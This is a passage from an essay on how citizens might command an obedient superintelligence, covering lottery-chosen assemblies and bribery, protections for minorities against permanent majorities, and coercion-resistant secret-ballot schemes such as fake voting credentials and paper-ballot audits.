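Frazier's council could be the starting point for an assembly that commands a superintelligence in one field, such as housing. It would need stricter rules:

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size | 300 members, drawn by lot from everyone eligible, with compulsory service |
| Term | Two years, and nobody serves twice |
| Rotation | 75 members leave and 75 join every six months |
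| Briefing | Three months before taking a seat, with supporters and critics of current policy each supplying half the material, and time for witnesses whom members choose |
| Major orders | Two votes, one before and one after a change of members |
| Removal of one member | A separate jury, drawn by lot, can remove a member for taking bribes or breaking the rules, but never for how he or she voted |
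| Removal of everyone | A petition can force a public vote on dismissing the whole assembly, and a new lottery then replaces it |

Rotation makes it harder to keep control of a captured assembly. If someone controlled 151 members spread evenly across the four intakes, about 38 of them would leave at the next change. Rotation by quarters also means that three quarters of the members always have some experience, although newcomers may just follow them. Voting on major orders twice, before and after a change of members, would bring in 75 people who had no part in the first decision and give everyone else up to six months to object.

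The power to remove members has to be held outside the assembly. A majority that could expel members would expel its opponents, and officials with that power would soon control the majority. Dismissing the whole assembly, however, gives the public less precise control than an election, because the new members would be another random sample of the same public. A new assembly would help if the old one had been corrupt, but if the old one had simply been persuaded by three months of evidence that most people never saw, the new one would probably reach the same conclusion.

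### The dispute over lottocracy

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with a system he calls lottocracy. He argues that voters know too little about what politicians do to hold them to account, so the rich and powerful capture the politicians. In Rutgers' interview *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, he complains that the US Congress is 80 percent male and has far more than its share of millionaires. He wants many legislatures, each with 300 random citizens and a single subject, such as transport or farming. He proposed 30 legislatures in that interview, while *Lottocracy*, Greene's (2026) review of his book, gives the number as 20. Members would serve three years, with 100 replaced each year, according to The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014).

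The political theorist Hélène Landemore also argues that a varied group can reason better than a group of similar experts, because its members notice different things. She adds that a lottery treats people as equals, since everyone has the same chance of ruling.

A superintelligence weakens the argument from variety on questions of fact, because it would notice more than any 300 people. The argument survives on questions of value, because a tenant and a landlord still know different things about how a housing order would affect them. An equal chance of serving is worth less than it sounds, because the chance is small. In a country of 40 million adults, an assembly that takes 150 new members a year gives each person roughly a 1 in 4,400 chance of serving over 60 years. Guerrero's 30 legislatures would raise that to about 1 in 220, but almost everyone would still never serve.

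Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati reject lottocracy altogether in *The lottocratic mentality* (2024). Lafont mainly objects that it requires everyone outside the assembly to defer blindly to the few people inside it. The blog post *Lafont argues that normal people cannot be trusted with power* (2024), by a critic of hers, quotes her as saying that the public would have "no formal tools of holding them accountable". In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she argues that no system built on such deference is self-government.

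Supporters of lotteries reply that assembly members are "like us", so we can expect them to decide as we would if we had studied the question. But deliberation makes members less typical because it makes them better informed. The Republicans who went to Dallas for America in One Room were like other Republicans when they arrived. By the end, about half of those who had wanted fewer refugees no longer did, while Republicans at home had not changed their views. Lafont worries that an assembly's policies would keep drifting away from what the public accepts. An assembly that commanded a superintelligence would have less reason to win people over, since it might not need their cooperation.

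Another reply is that the public need not defer blindly. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing the random chamber with an elected one, so that the public could examine the random chamber's proposals before they became law. This is a good answer to Lafont, but it works by taking away the assembly's sole authority. I expect most people would accept orders from 300 strangers on scheduling housing repairs but object if the same strangers chose the country's goals. The case for letting an assembly decide alone is therefore strongest for small, easily corrected orders.

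### Fifty-one people to corrupt

Suppose a company would pay $1 billion to have the superintelligence ordered to build on protected land. If it needed the votes of 20 million of 40 million adults, it could offer them $50 each, and somebody would report it. With an assembly of 100, it could offer 51 members almost $20 million each. It would rarely need to bribe that many. If 48 members already supported the order, it would need only three more, and only those three would have to keep the secret.

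Guerrero's best argument for lotteries is that they prevent capture, because randomly selected citizens have no campaigns to fund or seats to defend. That removes only the kind of capture that elections cause. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* notes that somebody could still promise members well-paid jobs after their terms end, as happens with elected politicians. Guerrero proposes safeguards against this, but the review suspects they would work for elected politicians too.

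Threatening an assembly member takes fewer resources than bribing one, and ordinary citizens have no bodyguards. Persuasion takes fewer still, and it is legal. Current AI models have out-argued champion debaters in short conversations, and a superintelligence that ran the briefing would have three months with each member. There is also much more reason to study a member in detail than an ordinary voter, because the member has one vote in 100 rather than one in millions.

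The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks such bodies are most vulnerable when their task is open-ended. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, he proposes having randomly selected citizens oversee officials instead of writing laws. In the housing example, an assembly asked whether a plan breaks the ban on building on flood plains would have a fairly definite question to answer. An assembly asked to design the whole programme would depend on whoever supplied the options, and there would be many places to slip in a favour.

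### Secrecy, parallel assemblies and referendums

Hiding members' names would make the members hard to bribe or threaten. But it would stop the public from checking that they were real people who had won a fair lottery, so whoever ran the lottery could fill the seats with allies. Three hundred people would also struggle to hide a two-year job from everyone they know. Secrecy is more practical for a short task. Organisers could draw a jury on Monday, have it decide one narrow question by Friday, and publish the names the following week.

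Secret ballots are easier to defend in a randomly selected assembly than in an elected parliament, where they would prevent voters from judging their representatives. The assembly loses less because its members can't be re-elected. With a secret ballot, a bribed member could take the money and vote the other way, although Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) cautions that public debates would still let lobbyists reward people for saying what the lobbyists want.

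Parallel assemblies would decide the same question separately. If three assemblies of 100 all had to approve an order by majority vote, one that 60 percent of the public supported would pass about 92 percent of the time, and one that 48 percent supported would pass about 3 percent of the time. A single assembly of 300 that required 164 votes would do slightly better, at about 97 and 1 percent, but a forceful member or a slanted briefing could mislead all of it, rather than just one assembly of three. Most of that benefit would disappear if the same superintelligence briefed all three assemblies, so each would need its own advisers.

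Confirmation by referendum does the most to address both Lafont's objection and the risk of bribery. The public would no longer have to defer to the assembly, and bribing 51 people would achieve nothing unless millions of others agreed. Irish voters have used such a veto, in 2015 when they rejected a lower minimum age for presidents and again in 2024. But referendums take time, and citizens who could study only 26 questions a year could not confirm every order from even one busy assembly, let alone 30.

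A country could instead let most orders take effect after a waiting period unless enough people signed a petition for a vote, as the Swiss do with new laws. This would fail if an order was so dull that nobody outside the assembly noticed it. The members who voted against it are the most likely to notice, so the country could let any 60 of the 300 members send an order to a referendum. A briber would then need at least 241 members to stay silent. A stubborn fifth of the assembly could also use this rule to call too many referendums, so each group of 60 might be limited to its two or three most serious objections a year.

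## Protecting minorities from a permanent majority

Requiring a referendum to confirm an assembly's decisions can guard against a corrupt assembly, but it can't protect a minority when most voters are against it. Choosing the assembly by lottery doesn't solve this problem, because a representative assembly will have the same divisions as the public.

A permanent majority is a bloc that stays together across issues and so wins every vote. Suppose two countries each vote on 100 issues, and 60 percent of voters are on the winning side every time. In the first country, people divide differently on each issue, so a typical person wins about 60 votes and almost nobody wins fewer than 40. In the second, the same 60 percent vote together every time, so they win all 100 votes and everyone else wins none. The average is 60 wins per person in both countries. But losers in the first country can accept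 a defeat because they will win other votes, while the minority's votes in the second never change the result.

Northern Ireland came close to the second case. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, won every election to its parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972. By the usual account, the mostly Catholic nationalists got only one bill of their own passed in that time, a measure to protect wild birds.

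### Madison's shifting coalitions

James Madison, a principal drafter of the US constitution, complained of decisions made by "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority" (quoted in Hajnal, Gerber and Louch, *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, 2002). In the tenth of the *Federalist* papers (1787), he hoped that a country's size would guard against this, because a large country contains so many interests that a majority usually has to be a coalition, whose members will disagree on the next issue.

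Suppose farmers are 35 percent of voters, townspeople 35 percent and fishing families 30 percent. Any two groups can outvote the third. Farmers who treat the fishing families badly this year may need their votes next year, so they have a reason to be fair. This can fail in several ways:

- **One division decides everything.** If farmers and townspeople share a religion and vote by it, the fishing families lose every vote 70 to 30.
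- **One group has more than half the votes.** It needs no partners.
- **Groups can't trade support.** Legislators can swap votes, but millions of people casting secret ballots can't hold one another to a bargain. AI proxies might be able to.
- **The majority can organise easily.** Madison expected distance to keep people with a common motive from finding one another. A superintelligence could find them at once and draft the proposal that unites them.

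Madison was also defending elected representatives. He thought that a people who governed directly had no cure for this problem.

### Perfect enforcement

Minorities have often survived bad laws because governments enforced those laws poorly. In the 1850s, American federal law required northerners to help return people who had escaped from slavery. But some juries refused to convict those who broke the law, neighbours hid fugitives, and many fugitives reached Canada. California voters ended most bilingual education in 1998, but Hajnal and colleagues note that local authorities carried out the measure unevenly.

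An obedient superintelligence could find anyone in hiding, and it could enforce the majority's orders without relying on jurors or officials who might refuse. Strikes and revolts would achieve little against it, and the majority could order it to close the border so that no one could leave.

Perfect enforcement would also apply to protections for minorities, though. The US constitution has forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but southern states evaded the ban until the 1960s. An obedient system would have enforced it from the start. The rules in force when a permanent majority starts giving orders would matter much more than they do now, because neither side could count on slow or uneven enforcement.

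### How minorities fare in popular votes

The clearest evidence comes from Swiss municipalities where citizens used to vote on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) found that an applicant's country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, including language skills. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40 percent more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

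In 2003, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court banned secret ballots on citizenship applications, because rejected applicants have a right to appeal and voters in a secret ballot give no reasons that a court can review. Further rulings and new cantonal laws made about 600 municipalities transfer the decision from voters to elected councils. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, by Hainmueller and Hangartner, found that the share of eligible immigrants who became citizens each year rose after the transfer by about 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2 percent, an increase of about 60 percent (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 79).

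A sudden improvement in the applicants can't explain this, since applications took three to five years to reach a vote. A general change in attitudes doesn't seem to explain it either. Immigrants married to Swiss citizens could apply through a federal office instead, and their success rate did not change.

Politicians may have been as prejudiced as the people who elected them, but they had to justify each rejection, and a court could overrule them. The increase in approvals was largest where the main anti-immigrant party was strong and almost zero where it was weak. After successful appeals, councils approved more applicants the following year, but voters in places that still held popular votes did not. The protection therefore seems to have come mainly from the need to justify rejections and the possibility of court review, rather than from politicians' goodwill.

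These votes concerned named individuals who could not vote, so they are weaker evidence of how a majority treats fellow voters. Hainmueller and Hangartner expect people to be harsher towards whole groups than towards individuals they have read about. This is plausible, but these votes did not test it. Swiss voters showed some restraint in 2008, when they rejected a constitutional amendment that would have again allowed popular votes on citizenship.

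The American evidence is more disputed. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, examined more than three decades of ballot measures on subjects such as housing for racial minorities, school desegregation and gay rights. Voters approved more than three quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

*Majority Rule* (Lewis 2008) describes two replies to Gamble. Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler found that statewide measures against gay rights passed less often than other initiatives. Gamble had included city votes, so their finding fits Madison's view that large electorates are safer for minorities. Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette found that Swiss voters had approved comparatively few measures restricting minorities' rights. However, a low approval rate is little reassurance if the measures that pass do serious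 harm.

Hajnal and colleagues studied exit polls on 51 Californian ballot measures between 1978 and 2000. White voters had about a 62 percent chance of being on the winning side, and black, Latino and Asian American voters had a 59 to 60 percent chance. About two thirds of voters were white, but they did not form a permanent majority because they disagreed with one another. On measures aimed at racial or ethnic minorities, however, a typical white voter had a 70.5 percent chance of winning and a typical Latino voter had a 39.5 percent chance.

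Those measures were less than 5 percent of the total. But one of them denied public services to illegal immigrants and their children, and a count of wins gives it no more weight than a vote on a bond. Initiatives also seem to aim more often at restricting minorities' rights than at expanding them. Dyck and Lascher identified 15 Californian initiatives from 1946 to 2016 that aimed to restrict minorities' rights, and only one that aimed to expand civil rights.

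A campaign may do harm whatever the result. Research published by LSE (2013) suggests that campaigns against same-sex marriage in the 2004 US elections may have worsened attitudes to gay people, though the study does not show how long this lasted. Public acceptance of same-sex marriage rose sharply within a few years.

Most of these studies count results without comparing them with what a legislature would have done. John Matsusaka, whom Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, points out that legislatures passed almost all the segregation laws of the American South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Lewis compared American states with and without direct democracy and found that direct democracy tended to put minorities' rights at greater risk, but that this might depend on how the public felt about the group. Bochsler and Hug (2015), in *How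 minorities fare under referendums*, similarly argue that referendums push policy towards what voters want, whether that helps or hurts minorities. Vatter and Danaci (2010) write in *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?* that outcomes in Switzerland depend in large part on how well integrated the minority is and whether voters see it as a group of outsiders.

Popular command would probably have the same effect, but a stronger one. Minorities the public likes might do better than under a cautious parliament, as gay couples did in Ireland's 2015 referendum, but those it dislikes would need protection.

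### Fixed rights

A fixed right is a rule that overrides orders. For example, the rule "Never punish anyone for their religion" would protect a group of any size, even one person, and the system could check every order against it before acting.

Rights of this kind forbid the majority from acting against a minority in certain ways, but they rarely require it to provide anything. A majority could put every new hospital in its own towns without violating them. It could also get around these rights with neutrally worded laws, such as a ban on a style of building that only one religion uses.

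The Swiss experience suggests adding a duty to give reasons. The sponsors of an order that burdens some people more than others would have to state a permitted reason, and a court could cancel the order if the reason was false or inadequate. This worked when local councillors gave the reasons, but a majority with a superintelligence could get a convincing excuse for almost anything. The court would therefore also have to ask whether the majority would accept the same burden.

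### Supermajorities

A country can also require more than a simple majority of voters to approve an order. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that as the required share rises, people suffer less from decisions they oppose, but reaching a decision takes more time and bargaining. They held that the best rule minimises the sum of these two burdens.

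A superintelligence could change both. Perfect enforcement would make an unwanted order more harmful, while a tireless negotiator might make agreement cheaper. In this invented example, the first kind of cost doubles and the second halves:

| Share of voters who must agree | Harm from unwanted decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total now | Total with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
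| Just over 50% | 50 | 4 | 54 | 102 |
| 60% | 36 | 10 | 46 | 77 |
| 75% | 18 | 20 | 38 | 46 |
| 90% | 5 | 46 | 51 | 33 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The best voting threshold rises from 75 to 90 percent. Unanimity remains expensive because any voter can hold out for a bribe, and better negotiation doesn't remove the temptation to do so.

A 1969 result by the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor seems to favour simple majorities. If people vote independently and are equally likely to favour or oppose any change, simple majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way. The second column below shows this for five voters. The third column assumes that three of them always oppose the other two, and that each side is equally likely to be the one that wants change.

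| Votes needed to pass | Chance of getting your way if everyone votes independently | Chance if three always oppose two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 69% | 100% for the three, 0% for the two |
| 4 of 5 | 63% | 50% for everyone |
| 5 of 5 | 53% | 50% for everyone |

The case for simple majority rule assumes that people vote independently, so it is much weaker when there is a permanent majority. In a five-person group where the same three members always outvote the other two, requiring four votes lowers the average member's chance of getting their way from 60 to 50 percent, but the two no longer lose every time.

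A supermajority rule protects minorities only by keeping things as they are. If existing laws already harm a minority, the rule makes those laws harder to change. Hajnal and Louch warn in *Are There Winners and Losers* that higher thresholds could hurt minorities who want to pass their own measures. The rule also does little for small groups. A united 3 percent could block an order only if the country required more than 97 percent approval, and then any other 3 percent could block any order too.

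### Double majorities and group vetoes

Requiring a majority of regions as well as a majority of voters, as Switzerland does, helps a minority only if it controls enough regions. Swiss Muslims are spread thinly, so the rule did not protect them from the ban on minarets.

A group veto can protect a minority wherever its members live. In Belgium, some laws need a majority of both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members of parliament. Three quarters of either group can also suspend most other bills that they think would seriously damage relations between the two groups. The bill then goes to a cabinet with equal numbers from each group. This second power is weaker, because it forces a negotiation but doesn't let one group block the bill outright.

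Vetoes help the groups named in the constitution but can shut out everyone else. Bosnia's constitution reserves its three-member presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, who could not stand for election.

A minority can also use vetoes to tyrannize others. The American politician John C. Calhoun argued in the nineteenth century that every major interest should be able to block the majority, and he most wanted to protect slaveholding. Southern senators later used the filibuster, which lets a minority keep a bill from a vote, to block laws against lynching for decades. Though a minority in the Senate, they were protecting a white majority's power over black southerners.

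A veto is therefore safest when it covers only a group's own vital interests, such as its language or schools. Even then, blocking action does more harm when a superintelligence could have carried it out. A group that could veto a cure for a disease until it received a larger share of the budget would have enormous bargaining power.

### Storable votes

A minority may not need to win often if it can win on the issues it cares about most. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed giving people a stock of votes to divide among several issues. Suppose 60 people oppose the other 40 on each of three issues, and everyone has three votes in total. If the majority spreads its votes evenly, it casts 60 on each issue. The minority can then win one issue by putting all 120 of its votes on it.

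In laboratory experiments with Thomas Palfrey and Raymond Riezman (2008), minorities won some votes this way, usually when they cared a lot and the majority did not. The groups as a whole lost little.

The scheme works only if the majority doesn't know how the minority will allocate its votes. If it knows where the 120 votes are going, it can put 121 there, divide its other 59 between the remaining issues and win all three. A superintelligence could probably predict the minority's choice, so it would have to refuse to tell the majority. An agenda-setter could also make the minority use up its votes by repeatedly proposing to close its schools, leaving it none for other issues.

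### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes on an issue with credits. The price in credits is the square of the number of votes bought, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, people should stop buying when the next one isn't worth its price. Someone who cares three times as much as another voter should buy about three times as many votes.

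Suppose 60 people mildly favour an order that would close a minority's schools, and 40 people oppose it and each care three times as much. In an ordinary vote, the order passes 60 to 40. Under quadratic voting:

- The 60 supporters buy one vote each, for 60 votes in total.
- The 40 opponents buy three votes each, for 120 votes in total.
- The order fails by 120 to 60.

The side with the greater total strength of feeling wins. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl proved that, if voters act independently and meet certain other conditions, the losses from wrong decisions shrink towards zero as the electorate grows.

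Voters can change the result by cooperating. The 60 supporters could agree to buy 2.1 votes each, for 4.41 credits, and win by 126 to 120. A permanent majority is already organised enough to do this. Splitting purchases also saves credits. Nine votes cost one person 81 credits, but nine people can buy one each for a total of 9. A rich supporter could therefore pay friends to buy votes, and anyone able to create false identities could split the purchases alone.

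Voters can also overstate how much they care. If credits are useless after the vote, the 60 have no reason to save them. They could each spend 9 credits too and win by 180 votes to 120, despite their mild preferences. Letting people use credits on later issues discourages this, but a majority that faces little opposition on most issues can save plenty for the few that matter to the minority. Using real money instead of credits would also give voters a reason to save, but it would let the rich buy more votes.

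Even without cheating, small groups need very strong feelings to win:

| Minority's share of voters | How many times as much each member must care | Credits each member spends for every credit an opponent spends |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | More than 1.5 | More than 2.25 |
| 20% | More than 4 | More than 16 |
| 10% | More than 9 | More than 81 |
| 3% | More than 32 | More than 1,000 |

Quadratic voting also gives weight to strong feelings that are bad, so if the 60 passionately hated the minority's religion, their hatred would count in full. It seems better suited to dividing a budget than to deciding whether a group keeps its schools.

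### Leaving

A minority that can't win votes might leave and govern itself. French-speaking Catholics in the north of the Swiss canton of Bern did this in the 1970s by forming a new canton, Jura. First the whole region voted, then districts that disagreed with the result could stay with Bern, and finally municipalities along the new border could choose a side. The town of Moutier only moved to Jura in 2026, so the process took half a century.

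Secession can help minorities that live close together on land that can support them. It offers little to people scattered across a country's cities, and it creates new minorities inside the new border. The threat to leave can also help a minority if the majority needs its taxes and work, but a majority with a superintelligence might not need either.

Those who left would also need a superintelligence of their own, or an enforceable share in the old one. Otherwise, their neighbours could change their climate, buy up what they needed or order the system to bring them back. The right to leave would have to be a rule that the remaining majority could not later cancel.

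### Who interprets the protections

Someone has to decide which groups have a veto, who belongs to them, and whether closing a school violates freedom of religion. If the majority decides, it can interpret the protections however it wants. If people choose their own group, members of the majority can join the minority and vote to give up its veto.

A jury drawn by lot would not solve this. If the permanent majority were 60 percent of the population, it would hold most of the seats on a random jury of 11 about 75 percent of the time, and on a jury of 101 about 98 percent of the time, so a larger jury would make things worse. A panel with equal numbers from each side would be fairer between the two, but somebody would have to define the sides first, and the panel could deadlock.

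The superintelligence could apply the rules more consistently than any court. But if it read an unclear right the way voters meant it, it would usually follow the majority that adopted that right. If it used its own idea of fairness, it would overrule the citizens it was supposed to obey. Before adopting the rights, voters could narrow its choices by making it publish how it would decide several hundred concrete cases, so that minorities could object to particular answers. New kinds of cases would still arise, and the system or a court would have to interpret the rules again.

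People often accept limits on majorities because they may be in the minority next time, but members of a permanent majority don't have this reason. A minority can therefore best secure its rights before popular command begins, while the majority still needs the minority's work and cooperation.

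## Secret ballots, coercion and honest counts

Rights and vetoes protect a minority only if the superintelligence receives an honest count of the votes. The people who most need that protection may also be the easiest to frighten. A tenant whose landlord cares about the result can vote freely only if the landlord will never learn how she voted.

An honest vote has to meet five requirements:

- only eligible people vote;
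- each of them votes once;
- nobody can find out how anyone else voted;
- anyone can check the count;
- voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to.

Protecting voters from coercion conflicts with letting everyone check the count. The easiest way to let everyone check is to publish each voter's name next to their vote, but then landlords and vote buyers can see how each person voted. Replacing the names with secret numbers doesn't help, because a voter who can find her number on the list can show it to a buyer and collect the money.

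Polling stations resolve the conflict physically. Voters mark their ballots alone in a booth, drop them into a box with hundreds of others, and take home no receipt they could sell. Observers from rival parties watch the box until the count is over. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *TRIP*, call this the accepted best practice, but add that it means long queues and is hard on people who live abroad. An electorate that votes on 26 questions a year would want something more convenient.

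### Checking a count without trusting the computer

An election is end-to-end verifiable if voters can check that their own ballots are in the count as they intended, and anyone can check that the result matches the recorded ballots. Software independence, a related standard from Ronald Rivest and John Wack, requires that an undetected change or error in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A touchscreen machine that stores only an electronic total fails this test. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes if people check enough of the ballots against its results.

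Internet voting can offer end-to-end verifiability without paper:

1. The voter's device encrypts the vote and posts it on a public board, next to the voter's name.
2. After voting closes, several organisations take turns to shuffle the encrypted votes and remove one layer of encryption. Each publishes a mathematical proof that it didn't alter any votes.
3. Anyone can check the proofs and count the readable votes at the end.

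Nobody can connect names to votes unless all the organisations collude. But the voter's device has the random numbers it used for the encryption, and she can use them to prove to a buyer how she voted. A bully can also check the board to see whether she voted.

### Real and fake credentials

Cryptographers had already designed voting systems that gave voters no receipt. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2013), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, argue that this is not enough, because a bully without a receipt can still:

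- order someone not to vote, and check the list of people who did;
- make her submit a randomly composed ballot, which wastes votes in districts that oppose him;
- demand her secret voting key and vote in her place.

Their solution, first proposed in 2002, lets voters lie convincingly. Each voter has a credential, a secret string that makes a ballot count, and can invent fake credentials that look the same.

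1. **Registration.** The registrar gives the voter a real credential and publishes an encrypted copy beside her name on the roll.
2. **Voting under duress.** She gives the bully a fake credential, or votes with it while he watches.
3. **Voting freely.** When she is alone, she votes again with the real credential. Ballots arrive anonymously, so the bully can't tell that she has done so.
4. **Removing fake votes.** The authorities discard repeat votes from the same credential and shuffle the rest. They then compare the encrypted credential on each ballot with those on a shuffled copy of the roll, using a test that reveals only whether two encrypted strings match. Ballots without a match drop out.
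5. **Counting.** The authorities decrypt the remaining votes and publish proofs that they followed every step.

Someone who coerces a voter learns how many ballots had bad credentials, but not whose they were. Officials or volunteers can add fake ballots so that a single one doesn't stand out.

Juels and colleagues define coercion resistance through a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the voter gives a bully a fake key and votes as she likes, or gives him her real key and doesn't vote. The bully has to guess which happened. The system is coercion-resistant if his guesses are at most negligibly better than those of someone who sees only the final totals.

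Those totals can still expose her. If everyone else in a village votes yes and she votes no, the bully will know. A ballot with room for free text is worse, because he can order her to write a particular string of nonsense and then look for it in the published results. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes for this reason. The same trick would work on a system that gathers citizens' written opinions and publishes quotations from them. It also works on long ballots. If a ballot has 26 yes-or-no questions, a bully who cares about one of them can dictate any of over 33 million patterns of answers to the other 25. A country should therefore publish totals for each question and never whole ballots.

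The original scheme is also slow, because the authorities have to compare every ballot with every other. With 40 million ballots, finding the repeat votes alone takes about 800 trillion comparisons. Merino and colleagues tested Civitas, an early system of this type, and estimated from smaller runs that it would take 1,768 years to count a million votes. Their own system, Votegral, adds tags to credentials and matches the tags directly, so counting time grows in proportion to the number of ballots. It counted a million votes in about 25 hours on one large server, compared with 27 hours for the Swiss Post system, which has no defence against coercion. At that rate, Votegral would take six weeks to count 40 million votes on one server, and presumably less on several.

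### The moment when nobody is watching

Fake credentials work only if the voter can receive the real one without the coercer seeing it. Juels and colleagues assume it is delivered over a channel that nobody can tap, and suggest the post or delivery in person. Votegral requires a visit to a registration office, which voters might need to repeat only every several elections.

The voter must be sure which credential is real but unable to prove it to anyone else. Votegral's registration stage, TRIP, achieves this through the order in which a machine prints. For a real credential, the machine first prints a code that commits it to an answer. The voter then picks an envelope from a pile and scans the random code on it, and the machine prints a reply that fits both codes. An honest machine can always produce this reply, but a machine passing off a fake credential as real can do so only if it knew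 the envelope's code before it printed anything. For a fake credential, the voter scans the envelope first, which lets the machine forge a matching set. The finished papers look the same, so only the voter in the booth knows which order the machine followed.

A dishonest machine could try to guess which envelope a voter will pick. Suppose half the envelopes in the booth secretly carry the same code, and the voter makes one real credential and one fake. The machine succeeds if she picks a duplicate for the real credential and a different code for the fake one, since her phone would detect two identical codes. The chance of this is about one in four, according to the formula in the published version, *TRIP* (2025). The chance of cheating ten such voters without anyone noticing is about one in a million.

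Ordinary voters have to be able to follow this procedure. In a study of 150 people in an American city, 83 percent created a real credential and cast a mock vote with it. At the same failure rate, nearly 7 million of 40 million voters would lose their votes, and those who had used a fake credential by mistake might never find out. When the machine misbehaved, 47 percent of people who had received some security education noticed and reported it, compared with 10 percent of those who had received none. Even a 10 percent reporting rate would expose large-scale fraud if the reports were believed, because the chance of tricking 50 voters without any of them reporting it would be below 1 percent.

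Filming the order of printing with a phone in the booth could defeat the whole design. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) compares this to the "ballot selfie" and suggests forbidding devices, as many polling stations do. *TRIP* lets voters who may be searched as soon as they leave delegate their vote to a political party while still in the booth and walk out with only fake credentials. That suits elections better than referendums, where a voter may disagree with every party on the question. Coerced voters must also trust the registrar not to help the coercer, although other voters can check the registrar's work for themselves.

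### Internet voting in practice

Estonia has let citizens vote online since 2005, and about half the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election were cast that way. Coerced voters can vote again later, and only the last vote counts. Merino and colleagues point out that a coercer can get around this by waiting until the last minute or by keeping the victim's identity card until voting ends. They also report that Estonia gave up end-to-end verifiability to make secret re-voting possible.

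Switzerland made the opposite choice. Swiss Post's system lets voters verify their votes but does nothing about coercion, perhaps because most Swiss people already vote by post, which lets a relative watch them fill in the ballot. Voters receive a sheet of codes in the mail. After they vote, the website displays a code for each choice, which they check against the sheet. A virus on their laptop can't fake the right code because it has no access to the sheet. Four separately run groups of servers handle the votes.

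In 2019, researchers found a flaw in the source code of an earlier version of Swiss Post's e-voting system. The flaw was in the proof meant to show that votes had been shuffled honestly. Whoever ran the shuffle could have changed votes and still produced a proof that passed. Swiss Post withdrew that version, and a few cantons began using a redesigned one in 2023. The episode supports publishing the code, since outsiders found the flaw. It also shows that experts can approve a proof system that fails to detect altered votes.

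Sunoo Park, Michael Specter, Neha Narula and Ronald Rivest oppose internet voting in *Going from Bad to Worse* (2021). They argue that online banking works despite frequent fraud because banks can find the fraud in customers' accounts and refund the money. Secret ballots leave voters no comparable record to check, and a stolen election can't be refunded. Someone stealing paper ballots must also do it box by box, whereas an attacker could use one flaw in a popular phone to alter millions of votes. Storing votes on a blockchain wouldn't help, because a compromised phone can change a vote before it is recorded.

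Honest mistakes can also ruin an election. In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design online voting systems, held its leadership election online. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. The association required all three parts so that no two trustees could conspire. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could read the result and the association had to run the election again. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers apparently thought a conspiracy much more likely than losing access to the result themselves.

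For the second election the association required only two of the three parts. Suppose each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing a key and a 2 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others:

| Parts needed | Chance that nobody can read the result | Chance that corrupt trustees can read the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 9 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

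Adding trustees reduces both risks, so large votes should have many. But the calculation would be meaningless if one attacker could break into every trustee's computer.

### What a superintelligence could break

An obedient superintelligence wouldn't rig a vote on its own initiative, but an official with temporary access could order it to do so before the voters had forbidden it. A foreign government could also attack the vote with its own superintelligence.

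| What the attacker can do | What fails | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Find software flaws | Voting on phones and laptops; trustees' keys | Marks on paper |
| Impersonate people | Registration by video, phone or email | Registration in person, with officials who know the area |
| Watch voters at home | Fake credentials and re-voting | Voting in a booth that people have searched |
| Run the count | Secrecy, if it holds the keys | Public proofs, if people check them with software it didn't write or alter |

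Juels and colleagues assume that the bully is somewhere else and can't constantly watch the voter or monitor her hard drive. A system that controlled the cameras and microphones in her home could see her use the real credential. She would then need a private place every time she voted, and voting online would lose its convenience.

Their security proof also assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and can't solve a particular mathematical problem. A superintelligence might solve that problem, and could then read the encrypted votes on the public board, including those from elections held decades earlier. Officials couldn't prevent this by destroying the records, as they can with paper ballots, because they can't recall every copy of a public file. Each time people voted, they would have to consider that a future government might learn what they chose.

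Even perfect encryption protects a threatened voter only if the bully is unsure how other people will vote, because he can compare the published total with a forecast. Suppose a superintelligence could predict each vote with 99 percent accuracy and made independent mistakes. Its forecast of the total among 40 million voters would typically be wrong by several hundred votes, enough to hide one person's disobedience. In a village of 500, it would typically be wrong by only about two, which would hide much less. Publishing only national totals would protect the villagers, but they could no longer check the count they watched against an official figure. National totals also wouldn't protect a large group. If the bully threatened 10,000 people and the national total was 10,000 votes below the forecast, he would know they had defied him and could punish them all.

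### Paper ballots and hand audits

Paper ballots don't have to mean slow counts. Scanners can count them in an evening, and people can then check the result with a random sample. Suppose the scanners report that an order passed with 50.3 percent, like the Swiss immigration initiative of 2014. If it really failed, at least 0.3 percent of the scanners' records must wrongly show a yes. The chance that n randomly chosen ballots all match their records is then at most

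0.997^n

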